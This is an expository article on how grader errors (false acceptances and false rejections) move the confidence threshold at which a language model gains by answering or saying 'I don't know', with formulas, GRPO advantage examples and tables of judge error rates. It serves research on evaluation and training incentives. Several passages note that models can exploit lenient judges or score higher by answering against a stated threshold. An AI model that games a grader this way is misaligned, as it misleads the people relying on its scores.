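# How grader errors shift the incentive to answer or abstain

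## How answers and abstentions are scored

A large language model is a program that generates text piece by piece. It can respond to a factual question with an answer or with an abstention, a reply such as "I don't know" that gives no answer. Developers score both kinds of reply during training and testing, and the scoring rule determines which kind scores higher. The score also depends on the grader, which determines whether an answer counts as correct. The simplest grader is a list of right answers. Often the grader is now another language model, and its mistakes can change which reply scores higher.

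Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

Most tests use binary grading, which gives one point for an accepted answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that a blind guess at someone's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has no chance. Because a wrong guess loses no points, guessing never scores worse than abstaining, and over thousands of questions it will score better.

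Kalai and colleagues state the general point as Observation 1, which concerns a question with a finite set of plausible replies, some of them abstentions. A grader is binary if it scores every reply 0 or 1, gives all abstentions 0, and gives at least one other reply 1. The test-taker does not know which replies earn the point, so its beliefs form a probability distribution over possible binary graders. Whatever that distribution is, at least one other reply has a higher expected score than any abstention.

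The proof starts from the fact that every possible grader gives the point to some reply. The chances of earning the point, added up over all replies, therefore come to at least 1, so some reply must have a chance above zero, while an abstention has a chance of exactly zero. Even a chance of 1 in 365 is enough for the argument, which depends only on whether the grader gives a reply the point, not on whether the reply is true. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the work published in *Nature*, keeps both the observation and this proof.

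Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks (standard test sets) that influential leaderboards use or that have become leaderboards themselves. Nine of them give no credit for "I don't know".

| How the benchmark scores a reply | Benchmarks | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice or exact match | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR, BBH | None |
| A program checks whether the reply followed instructions | IFEval | None |
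| Unit tests run on a software patch | SWE-bench | None |
| A language model checks equivalence to the right answer | Omni-MATH, MATH (level 5), Humanity's Last Exam (partly multiple choice) | None |
| A language model applies a ten-point rubric | WildBench | Partial |

WildBench is a doubtful exception. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 points to a reply that does not help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with flaws such as factual errors, so an honest "I don't know" may well score below a fabrication. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds no reward for abstaining in MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval or GSM8K, four other widely used benchmarks.

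### Setting a threshold with penalties

The classic way to discourage guessing is to deduct marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT and GRE once did. Kalai and colleagues propose a version with an adjustable strictness t between 0 and 1. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −t/(1−t).

Suppose the grader makes no mistakes and the model's answer has probability p of being right. The expected score of answering is

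p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t).

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero. Multiplying through by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, and the pt terms cancel, leaving p > t. So t is the intended threshold, the probability of being right above which answering should pay. An answer with an 80% chance of being right fares as follows:

| Intended threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at p = 0.8 | Better reply |
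|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.8 − 1.8 = −1.0 | Abstain |

The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds. The *Nature* version gives the correct value, 3. Setting t = 0 removes the penalty and restores binary grading, under which any chance of being correct justifies an answer.

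In *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues mostly describe the same incentive as a credit for abstaining: 1 for a right answer, t for "I don't know", 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting t from all three scores and dividing by 1 − t turns this rule into the penalty rule, so the two have the same threshold. For any three scores in which a right answer earns more than a wrong one, the threshold with a perfect grader is

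(abstention score − wrong score) / (right score − wrong score).

Two reward schemes common in work on abstention are equivalent. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) train models with a reward of 1 for an accepted answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a rejected answer. A ternary reward assigns separate values to correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers, most simply +1, 0 and −1. Doubling Yue and Vance's scores and subtracting 1 gives these values. The formula gives a threshold of one half for both schemes (0.5/1 and 1/2).

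Kalai and colleagues add that the test should tell the model the threshold. In the preprint they call this an explicit confidence target, and the instruction they suggest begins "Answer only if you are > t confident". The *Nature* version calls a test with stated scoring an "open rubric". Without a stated threshold, a model that abstains often can score higher or lower than one that rarely does, depending on the threshold used. Stating the threshold in the prompt lets one model, in principle, do best at every threshold by answering when its chance of being right exceeds t and abstaining otherwise. The thresholds may be fairly arbitrary. Kalai and colleagues would ideally match the penalty to the harm a wrong answer does, but they consider that impractical because the harm varies with the problem and the user.

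### Graders and their two errors

All of this arithmetic treats "right" and "accepted by the grader" as the same event. How far apart they are depends on the grader.

An answer key is a list of reference answers. In its simplest use, it accepts any reply that matches one of the listed strings. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of grading errors in model training, a rule-based checker extracts the final answer, converts it to a standard form and tests whether it is equivalent to the reference, using string rules, numerical tolerances or symbolic algebra. A good checker accepts 1.5 when the reference is 3/2. Other checkers run the reply, for example by running unit tests on a program.

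A model judge is a language model acting as the grader, and a reference-guided judge is one that sees the correct answer while grading. SimpleQA, introduced by Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, usually uses a reference-guided judge. The test consists of short questions with a single indisputable answer, and the judge grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reprints a version of the grading prompt, which gives the judge the question, a "gold target", the predicted answer and worked examples that show how much leeway to allow. In one example, "115k" and "124k" both count as correct, but "113k" does not. A false statement is still incorrect if it includes "I think".

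The same setup can supply the reward during training. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), the judge sees the question, the reference and the model's final answer, but not its reasoning, and returns a letter for correct, incorrect or abstention. The experimenters used different judges for training and final evaluation, so that if a model learned to exploit the training judge, this would not raise its evaluation score.

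A reference-free judge receives only the question and the proposed answer, so it has to rely on its own knowledge. Developers use one when there is no answer key. Yue and Vance use five such judges, each with roughly 8 to 13 billion parameters (small by current standards). Each judge returns a probability that the answer is correct. The experimenters choose a cut, the minimum probability for accepting an answer, and a higher cut makes the judge stricter.

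Any of these graders can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance occurs when the grader marks a wrong answer correct. For example, a reference-free judge might accept "15 June", a wrong date for Kalai's birthday, because it is plausible. The rate α is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts. A false rejection occurs when the grader marks a right answer wrong, and the rate β is the share of right answers that it rejects. In one of Yue and Vance's runs, a judge assigned a probability of 0.96 to Rome having been the capital of the Roman Republic, but it rejected the answer "Rome" because the acceptance threshold was above 0.98.

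*Checking the Checkers* defines the two rates the same way, under the names false positive and false negative, and notes that they depend on first deciding what counts as correct. If the reward is meant for valid reasoning, accepting a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive. The decision is easier for short factual questions, because only the final answer matters.

The rates α and β need to be measured separately, because a single figure for how often the grader agrees with the truth can hide the difference between them. For example, given 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, a grader with α = 0.4 and β = 0 gives credit for 16 of the wrong answers, while a grader with α = 0 and β ≈ 0.27 denies credit for 16 of the right ones. Both graders agree with the truth 84% of the time.

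Real graders tend to be too strict or too lenient. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a study of grading in mathematics, finds that rule-based checkers often reject correct answers, and do so more as the model in training gets stronger. It also finds that model-based graders are more accurate on fixed sets of answers but easier for a model to exploit during training.

### From grades to behaviour

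Test grades affect a model only indirectly, through developers who pick the version with the better score. In reinforcement learning, grades affect the model directly, because the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. Many of the experiments on abstention use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to DeepSeekMath, a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each question, the model being trained generates a group of replies, and the grader scores all of them. The algorithm then calculates each reply's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the reply's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, with limits on the size of each update and usually a penalty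 for drifting far from the original model. Because of this subtraction and division, the 1/0.5/0 and +1/0/−1 schemes yield identical advantages.

Suppose a model gives eight replies to one question: one right answer, five wrong answers and two abstentions. Under Yue and Vance's rewards, with a perfect grader, the average reward is 0.25. The abstentions earn 0.5 each, which is above average, so training makes "I don't know" more likely on this question. Training pushes the right answer up more than it does the abstentions, but it also pushes the five wrong answers down, so answering becomes less likely overall. Now suppose the grader sees the same replies but falsely accepts three of the five wrong answers. The average rises to 0.625, which puts the abstentions below average, so training makes "I don't know" less likely.

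Binary grading in GRPO discourages abstention even when the grader makes no errors. An abstention earns 0, so its advantage is negative whenever another reply in its group earns the point. If every reply in the group earns 0, the comparison gives no signal, so it doesn't encourage abstention either. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* argues that under these rewards no training signal touches the option to decline. If anything, that seems to understate the problem, because a negative advantage is a signal that makes abstaining less likely.

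Four of Kalai and colleagues' ten benchmarks rely at least partly on a language model to grade, and they warn in a note to the preprint's table that such a grader may occasionally score an incorrect bluff as correct. They also observe, in the preprint and again in *Nature*, that model judges sometimes accept long wrong answers even in mathematics, and that this can encourage hallucination. But their threshold t is based on the assumption that an answer with probability p of being right also has probability p of earning the point. If a grader has nonzero α or β, these probabilities generally differ, and answering has a higher expected score than abstaining above some other level of confidence, the effective threshold. They do not work out where that level lies for a given pair of error rates, or whether models trained and tested with fallible graders move toward it.

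## How grader errors move the break-even confidence

Finding the effective threshold, p*, takes a few lines of expected-value arithmetic. Suppose a model's answer has probability p of being right. The grader gives credit in two situations. Either the answer is right and the grader does not falsely reject it, which has probability p(1 − β), or the answer is wrong and the grader falsely accepts it, which has probability (1 − p)α. The chance of acceptance is the sum:

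p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α = α + (1 − α − β)p.

With a perfect grader, the chance that an answer is marked correct is p, the probability that it is right. With an imperfect grader, that chance rises linearly with p, from α for an answer that is certainly wrong to 1 − β for one that is certainly right.

Now take the scoring rule from *Nature*, with 1 for an accepted answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a rejected answer. On average, answering earns its chance of acceptance and abstaining earns t. Answering therefore pays when α + (1 − α − β)p > t, which means when p is above

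p* = (t − α)/(1 − α − β).

The penalty version is the same rule on another scale, so it has the same p*.

The last step divides by 1 − α − β, so it is valid only if α + β < 1, meaning that the grader accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. If α + β = 1, the grader accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, so answering is either always better than abstaining or never better, regardless of the model's confidence. If α + β > 1, the inequality reverses, and answering is better only when the model is likely enough to be wrong.

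This derivation combines two older ideas. The first is the optimal "reject rule", which is to answer only when the probability of being correct exceeds a threshold set by the penalties. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), a study of whether open models obey stated scoring rules, credits this rule to a 1970 paper by Chow. The second idea, a separate error rate for each true class, comes from statistical work on learning from mislabelled data. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the rewards of language models and obtains the same acceptance formula. Combining the two ideas gives p*, which reduces to Kalai and colleagues' threshold, t, when α and β are zero.

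### A worked example

*Checking the Checkers* gives α = 0.336 and β = 0.162 for a model judge on a mathematics test, taking the rates from Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. With these rates, 1 − α − β is 0.502, so at t = 0.5 the effective threshold is 0.164/0.502, or about 0.33. The table compares this judge with a rule-based checker from the same source, which accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of the right ones.

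| Intended threshold t | p* with the model judge (α = 0.336, β = 0.162) | p* with the rule-based checker (α = 0, β = 0.104) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Below 0: always answer | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | Above 1: never answer | Above 1: never answer |

The model judge's column runs from "always" to "never" because its errors keep the chance of acceptance between α and 1 − β. When t is at or below α, which is 0.336 for this judge, even an answer that is almost certainly wrong earns more on average than "I don't know". A developer who sets t at 0.25 to encourage some caution therefore gives the model no incentive to abstain. When t is at or above 1 − β, which is 0.838 for this judge, even an answer that is certain to be correct earns no more on average than an abstention. The model has a reason to answer some questions and decline others only when t is between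 0.336 and 0.838.

Within that range the two errors pull in opposite directions. Consider an answer exactly at the intended threshold, with p = t. It is wrong with probability 1 − t, so false acceptances add α(1 − t) to its chance of acceptance. It is right with probability t, so false rejections take away βt. The two effects cancel when α(1 − t) = βt, which gives

t = α/(α + β).

The cancellation point for the example judge is about 0.675. The judge's errors encourage guessing at thresholds below this point and abstaining at thresholds above it. For example, they lower the break-even confidence p* from 0.5 to 0.33 when t is 0.5, but raise it from 0.75 to 0.82 when t is 0.75. Whether a judge is too lenient or too strict for teaching abstention therefore depends on t. The errors also multiply the distance from the cancellation point by 1/(1 − α − β), which is about 2 here. A threshold of 0.5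 is 0.175 below the cancellation point, and its p* is about 0.35 below it.

The same cancellation point applies when a judge measures accuracy instead of supplying a reward. Lee, Zeng and colleagues, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the share of answers a judge accepts overstates a model's true accuracy when that accuracy is below α/(α + β) and understates it when it is above. In their example, α is 0.3 and β is 0.1, so the bias disappears at an accuracy of 0.75. A judge with those error rates would leave an intended threshold of 0.75 unchanged, even though it accepts 30% of wrong answers. The same judge would lower an intended threshold of 0.5 to an effective threshold of 0.33.

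When a judge returns a probability, developers can trade one type of error for the other by moving the cutoff. Yue and Vance report both error rates for one such judge, Qwen3.5-9B, on trivia answers from Llama-3.1-8B. They give 0.5 credit for "I don't know", so t is 0.5, and the last column shows the result of the formula.

| Cut (minimum probability for acceptance) | α | β | p* at t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
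| 0.500 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 0.798 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| 0.940 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| 0.982 | 0.02 | 0.56 | Above 1: never answer |

The judge has the same information in every row. Changing only the cut shifts the incentive from answering nearly everything to answering nothing. Of these four cuts, only 0.798 keeps the break-even confidence near the intended 0.5.

### High thresholds and no threshold

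At t = 0.9, the rule-based checker in the worked example makes refusing every question the best policy, by a small margin, because it accepts 89.6% of right answers and the threshold is 90%. This happens even though the checker never accepts a wrong answer and looks like much the better grader.

In the penalty version, a rejected answer loses 9 points at t = 0.9, so falsely rejecting a correct answer lowers its score by 10 points, from 1 to −9. With a false-rejection rate β of 0.104, a model that is certain of its answer, and correct, scores 1 − 10 × 0.104 = −0.04 on average. In general, a false rejection lowers the score by 1/(1 − t), so answering can score better than abstaining only if β is below 1 − t. That means under 10% at t = 0.9, under 5% at 0.95 and under 1% at 0.99, the highest threshold that Moon states in a prompt.

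False acceptances do little to offset false rejections at high thresholds. Each false acceptance raises the model's score by as much as a false rejection lowers it, but at 90% confidence only one answer in ten is wrong and could benefit. Around that threshold, a one-percentage-point increase in the false rejection rate has nine times the effect of the same increase in the false acceptance rate. People want high thresholds where a wrong answer does the most harm, but at those thresholds a few false rejections remove the incentive to answer at all.

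Under plain binary grading (t = 0), no combination of grader errors gives abstaining a higher expected score than answering. The expected score of an answer is p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α. Neither term can be negative and an abstention scores 0, so abstaining can at best tie, which happens only when the grader has no chance of accepting the answer. This holds even for a grader that is worse than chance, because the argument never divides by 1 − α − β. The errors do change the expected score of a guess. An answer with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average with a perfect grader and 0.386 with the example judge.

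The derivation so far assumes that the grader recognises every abstention. If it sometimes marks "I don't know" as correct, abstentions score above zero on average, and abstaining could then beat a poor enough guess.

### Misread abstentions

The more damaging mistake is to mark an abstention as a wrong answer. Suppose the grader does this to a share m of abstentions. Abstaining then earns t only with probability 1 − m, and the effective threshold becomes

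p* = ((1 − m)t − α)/(1 − α − β).

For any t above zero, misreading abstentions makes answering more attractive. If the grader is otherwise perfect, m = 0.1 lowers a threshold of 0.5 to 0.45 and one of 0.9 to 0.81. The example judge's other errors double the effect. With m = 0.1, its effective threshold falls from 0.33 to 0.23 at t = 0.5 and from 0.82 to 0.68 at t = 0.75. At t = 0.9, answering was never worthwhile with the other errors alone, but with m = 0.1 it becomes worthwhile above a confidence of 0.94. Misread abstentions therefore partly mask the other errors, and a model that answers some questions under a demanding rule doesn't prove that the grader is sound. If m reaches 1, abstentions never earn anything and grading becomes binary, whatever the official rule.

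Moon's data suggest that m can be much larger than 0.1 with a crude grader. The 12 model checkpoints in that study (saved versions from different stages of training) received Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule in the prompt. A language model then graded their replies, classifying 12.7% as abstentions stated in the first sentence and another 7.7% as abstentions not stated there. A rule-based grader that looks for a phrase such as "I don't know" in the first sentence would miss the second group, which is about 38% of all abstentions. If it marked those replies wrong, and otherwise had the example judge's error rates, p* at t = 0.75 would drop from 0.82 to 0.26. The 38% depends on how the language model graded evasive replies. Its grading has some support, since it agreed with labels from a blind audit on 97.1% of 240 randomly chosen replies.

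Model judges with access to the reference answer probably misread fewer abstentions, though the evidence is indirect. *TRAPSBench* (2026) tests whether models that process images abstain when they should. Three judges decided whether each reply abstained and whether it was correct, and all three agreed on 88.3% to 99.5% of verdicts, depending on the task and dataset. They agreed least on whether a reply to an ill-posed question counted as an abstention or a real answer. Judges can also agree and all be wrong. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training models to abstain, uses a smaller judge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, that earlier researchers had found to match human annotation 82.3% of the time.

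### Comparing replies within a group

In GRPO, a reply's reward matters only relative to the rewards of the other replies in its group. On average a right answer earns 1 − β and a wrong answer earns α, so the gap between them is 1 − α − β. If every reply in the group is an answer, any reward the errors add equally to all of them cancels when the algorithm subtracts the group's average. El Mansouri and colleagues derive this cancellation for GRPO. False acceptances no longer add a separate bonus and only help shrink the gap between right and wrong answers, through the factor 1 − α − β.

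Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, identify the factor as Youden's index, J, an old measure of how well a test separates two classes. After the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation σ, the average advantage of a right answer over a wrong one is J/σ. In their model of training, right answers displace wrong ones if J is above zero, and wrong answers displace right ones if it is below zero. At J = 0, training favors neither.

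An abstention breaks this cancellation because its reward is fixed, while false acceptances raise the average reward of the answers. The table below uses a group of eight replies, with two right answers, three wrong answers and three abstentions worth 0.5 each. It gives each reply's expected reward minus the expected group average for a perfect grader, for the example judge, and for an imaginary judge with the example's two error rates swapped.

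| Reply | Perfect grader | α = 0.336, β = 0.162 | α = 0.162, β = 0.336 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer (2 replies) | +0.563 | +0.315 | +0.250 |
| Wrong answer (3 replies) | −0.438 | −0.187 | −0.252 |
| Abstention (3 replies) | +0.063 | −0.023 | +0.086 |

Both imperfect judges have J = 0.502, so both score right answers 0.502 higher than wrong ones on average, and they would be interchangeable in a group with no abstentions. In this group, the example judge makes "I don't know" less likely and the swapped judge makes it more likely, because 40% of the five answers are right, which is above the example judge's effective threshold of 0.33 but below the swapped judge's 0.67. In general, an abstention scores above the group average exactly when the share of right answers among the attempts is below p*. Rad and colleagues need only a positive J for learning to go the right way, but a positive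 J is not enough to preserve abstention. If α is above t, right answers still score higher than wrong ones, but both score higher on average than "I don't know", so training makes abstention less likely even on questions where the model is hopeless.

These figures are averages. A real verdict is all or nothing, so single groups scatter around them.

Pan and colleagues start from the ternary reward and estimate p as the share of attempts that are right. They then add 1 minus twice this share to the advantage of each abstention, which raises the advantage on hard questions and lowers it on easy ones. But the algorithm can measure only the share of attempts that the judge accepts. With the example judge, a group in which 40% of the attempts are right has an average acceptance rate of about 54%. The intended adjustment of +0.2 becomes −0.07, so the method would discourage abstention on a question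 where it was meant to encourage it.

Dividing by the standard deviation adds a complication when the credit for abstaining is not 0.5. Imagine a group of only two replies, one answer and one abstention. If the grader accepts the answer, the answer's advantage is +1 and the abstention's is −1, and if the grader rejects the answer, the signs are reversed. The credit t affects neither outcome, as long as it lies between 0 and 1. Answering therefore pays whenever the chance of acceptance is above one half, even if the developer set t at 0.9. In larger groups the credit matters more, but any group that contains just two different rewards has this property. For this reason Yue and Vance left out the division in the runs where they raised the credit to 0.85. At a credit of exactly 0.5 the division does no harm, because the rewards for accepted and rejected answers then lie equally far from the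 abstention's. (A developer who knows α and β could in principle choose the credit so as to undo the shift in the threshold.)

### What the formula takes for granted

Using a single α and a single β for all questions is the most doubtful simplification. *Checking the Checkers* describes a reference-free judge that rejected 49.0% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% to the easiest. With an intended threshold of 0.5 and no false acceptances, those rates would put the effective threshold at 0.98 on the hard problems and 0.50 on the easy ones. An average β would therefore understate the threshold on hard problems, where a model most needs to decide whether to abstain.

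At the strictest cut in the table above, the judge accepts only 44% of right answers, so the formula implies that a model should refuse every question. In Yue and Vance's runs, the Llama models trained with that cut abstained on only 61% of new questions. A likely explanation is that the rejections were concentrated on certain questions. Across the judges they examined, 87% of the variation in verdicts at this cut lay between questions, and the rest lay between different answers to the same question. Answering was still worthwhile on the questions where the judge accepted right answers. Yue and Vance also tried to predict the differences between judges using an expected-reward rule with no fitted constants. At the strictest cut, it did worse than guessing the average for every judge (an R² of −0.68).

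Error rates can also drift during training. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained models on school mathematics, using their own reference-free verdicts as the reward. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 0.65 to 0.91, while β stayed at about 0.04. Zhou gave no credit for abstaining. With a credit of 0.75, the effective threshold would have started at about 0.32 and vanished by the end of training. The model would then have gained nothing by abstaining, even though it was right only a fifth of the time.

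The formula also assumes that the model has a usable estimate of p and acts on it. Moon found little evidence of this in small open models. When the prompt told the models to reply with either an answer or "I abstain", raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered their average abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have raised it. Telling the models how likely a candidate answer was to be correct barely helped.

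A model that follows the stated threshold t perfectly can still miss the best score, because the score-maximizing threshold is p*. Suppose the example judge is grading at t = 0.5 and the model is 40% sure of an answer. The model earns 0.5 if it abstains as instructed, and 0.537 on average if it answers anyway. During a test, the model can't discover α and β, so this gap mostly affects how models rank. During training, the rewards reflect the grader's errors, so the model can drift towards p* without estimating them.

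How close it gets depends on the training. In Rad and colleagues' idealised analysis, which leaves out the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, noise with a positive J slows learning but does not change where it ends. El Mansouri and colleagues include that penalty and find that final accuracy is strictly lower than with clean rewards, so the two results are compatible. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* also reports a lasting loss of accuracy, at least for small models. Its experiment injected both kinds of error into GRPO training on school mathematics, and the loss persisted even with many more sampled replies per question.

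None of these analyses includes abstention, but Rad and colleagues observe that this kind of training can only amplify replies the model already produces, and this applies directly to abstention. If a model never says "I don't know" in its samples, the grader has no abstention to reward, whatever the value of p*. The formula also treats each question as a separate decision, with its own p and its own best reply. But a single network answers all the questions, so a verdict on one can change how the model replies to similar ones.

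## How often model judges wrongly accept and wrongly reject

The effective threshold depends on the grader's two error rates, α for false acceptances and β for false rejections. To estimate them, researchers run the grader on a fixed set of answers and compare its verdicts with trusted labels, usually from people. Model judges usually accept too many wrong answers, especially when they have no reference answer, while rule-based checkers reject too many correct ones. When the intended threshold t is 0.5, accepting too much rewards guessing and rejecting too much rewards abstaining.

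### Judges that accept too much

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested how well 14 language models judge programming feedback. Models wrote comments to help high-school students fix 366 faulty Python programs they had written for 69 assignments. Human experts labelled the comments from six of those models, nearly 6,000 in all, as valid or invalid. Many different comments can be valid for the same program, so the judges had no single right answer to compare against.

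Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid comments but rejected under 25% of the invalid ones, so β is below 0.04 and α is above 0.75. Because α is above 0.5, a model graded by such a judge at t = 0.5 should always answer, however low its confidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strictest judge, rejected 53.5% of the invalid comments but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones, which gives an effective threshold p* of 0.09.

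Overall agreement with the experts would hide this problem, because only about 8% of the comments were invalid. A judge that accepts 96% of valid comments and catches 25% of invalid ones agrees with the experts about 91% of the time. A program that accepted every comment without reading it would agree with them 92% of the time.

Models also often accept their own wrong answers. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), models that checked their own solutions to OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, flagged only 9–13% of the wrong ones, so α was between 0.87 and 0.91. They rejected few correct solutions.

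*Verification Mirage* (2026) covers 30 combinations of model and dataset on questions about medical images. When models checked their own answers, the odds of a mistaken verdict (the probability of a mistake divided by the probability of no mistake) were 56 times higher for wrong answers than for right ones. We can use this ratio to calculate α from β, though the ratio alone gives neither. If β is 5%, α is about 75%. If β is above 1.8%, α is above one half, so guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining at t = 0.5.

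The example judge from the previous section, which Cai and colleagues tested on the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500, has less lopsided error rates. *Checking the Checkers* also reports error rates for a weak judge that decided whether replies met each criterion in a rubric, measured against labels from a panel of stronger models. The judge wrongly accepted 10.3% of unmet criteria in medicine and 19.8% in science, and wrongly rejected 6.8% of met criteria in medicine and 4.4% in science. If one such verdict decided the reward, p* would be 0.48 in medicine and 0.40 in science, so the incentive to guess would be mild.

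Yue and Vance's trivia judge is a recent example of the same leniency on short factual questions, the type most relevant to abstention. Its p* was close to zero with a cutoff of 0.5.

### Graders that reject too much

*From Accuracy to Robustness* describes an audit of three rule-based checkers on answers to questions from four mathematics datasets. GPT-4o, which saw the reference answers, supplied the labels. Its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance: 0 is what chance would give and 1 is perfect.)

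Over 99% of the answers that the checkers accepted were right. This precision depends partly on how many of the sampled answers were right, so it doesn't equal 1 − α, but it does limit α. Even if 80% of the answers were right, α could be at most about 0.035. The checkers rejected 14% of right answers on average and 22% on the hardest dataset, Skywork-OR1. On general science questions, one widely used checker rejected 53% of right answers. With that checker and t = 0.5, abstaining always has a higher expected score than answering, because even an answer that is certainly right has only a 47% chance of acceptance.

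Many of these rejections come from the format of the answer. Cai and colleagues give the example of a checker that rejects 12/36 because the reference is 1/3. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested this systematically by rewriting reference answers without changing their mathematical meaning, so every rejection was an error. The audit covers 307,420 verdicts from four checkers. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the share of rewrites accepted ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%, and whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93% of one checker's failures on forms it was supposed to handle. At t = 0.5, those acceptance rates would give a p* between 0.53 and 0.93. But this was a stress test, and a model that writes its answers in the expected format would face far fewer rejections.

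The abstract of *TinyV*, which presents a small model for catching false rejections, puts false negatives at over 38% of model responses in a large mathematics dataset. This widely quoted figure is easy to misread. *Checking the Checkers* describes it more precisely as the share of *rejected* responses that were correct, 38.5% of 226,000. β is instead the share of correct responses that were rejected. Assuming the checker accepted no wrong answers, β would be about 0.63 if half of all responses were correct and about 0.16 if four fifths were.

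Models can also be too strict. *Checking the Checkers* cites El Mansouri and colleagues' measurements of AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model, which is trained to score answers rather than give a verdict. The model accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones, which raises p* to 0.82. The experimenters made the wrong answers by corrupting right ones, which may make them easier to spot than a model's natural mistakes, so α could be higher in practice.

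*From Accuracy to Robustness* reports a second case, in which model judges saw only the answers that a rule-based checker had failed to accept, along with the references. One judge with 7 billion parameters recognised 59% of the right answers in this leftover set, and 79% of the answers it accepted were right. A baseline that guessed at random had a precision of 17%, so roughly 17% of the leftover answers were right. These figures give an α of about 0.03, a β of about 0.41 and a p* of about 0.84. The answers were difficult to judge because showing that two expressions were equal often took several steps of algebra.

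The table lists the main rates, with β treated as zero for the partial checks, which the next part explains, and for models checking their own solutions.

| Grader and answers | α | β | p* at t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models checking their own Olympiad solutions (*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*) | 0.87–0.91 | Near 0 | Always answer |
| Most judges of programming feedback (Jain and colleagues) | Above 0.75 | Below 0.04 | Always answer |
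| Gemini 2.5 Pro on programming feedback (Jain and colleagues) | 0.465 | 0.162 | 0.09 |
| Partial checks of logic puzzles (*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*) | 0.44–0.65 | Near 0 | 0.11 to always answer |
| Model judge on MATH-500 (Cai and colleagues) | 0.336 | 0.162 | 0.33 |
| Public tests of programs (*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*) | 0.09–0.18 | Near 0 | 0.39–0.45 |
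| Rule-based checker on MATH-500 (Cai and colleagues) | 0 | 0.104 | 0.56 |
| Rule-based checkers, average over four mathematics datasets (*From Accuracy to Robustness*) | Near 0 | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| Rule-based checkers on Skywork-OR1 (*From Accuracy to Robustness*) | Near 0 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model (El Mansouri and colleagues) | 0.02 | 0.392 | 0.82 |
| Rule-based checker on general science (*From Accuracy to Robustness*) | Near 0 | 0.53 | Above 1: never answer |

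### What the grader checks

Models tend to be lenient graders and rules strict ones, but not always. *Checking the Checkers* concludes that the direction of error depends on what the grader checks and who built it. A rule that compares a final answer with a reference mostly errs by rejecting right answers, because they can take forms the rule doesn't recognise. A rule that tests only part of what makes an answer right errs by accepting wrong ones. For example, a few public tests will pass any program that handles those cases, and a check of some of a logic puzzle's constraints will pass a solution that breaks the others. A fully correct answer passes these partial checks, so their β should be close to zero.

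Errors of this kind are systematic. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, points out that test suites for code accept the same wrong programs every time. The chance of false acceptance is 1 for a wrong program that the tests miss and 0 for one that they catch, so the average α doesn't describe either case.

Unit tests can also be too strict. *Checking the Checkers* cites an audit of tests that language models wrote to repair weak test suites. In 61.9% of cases, the new tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

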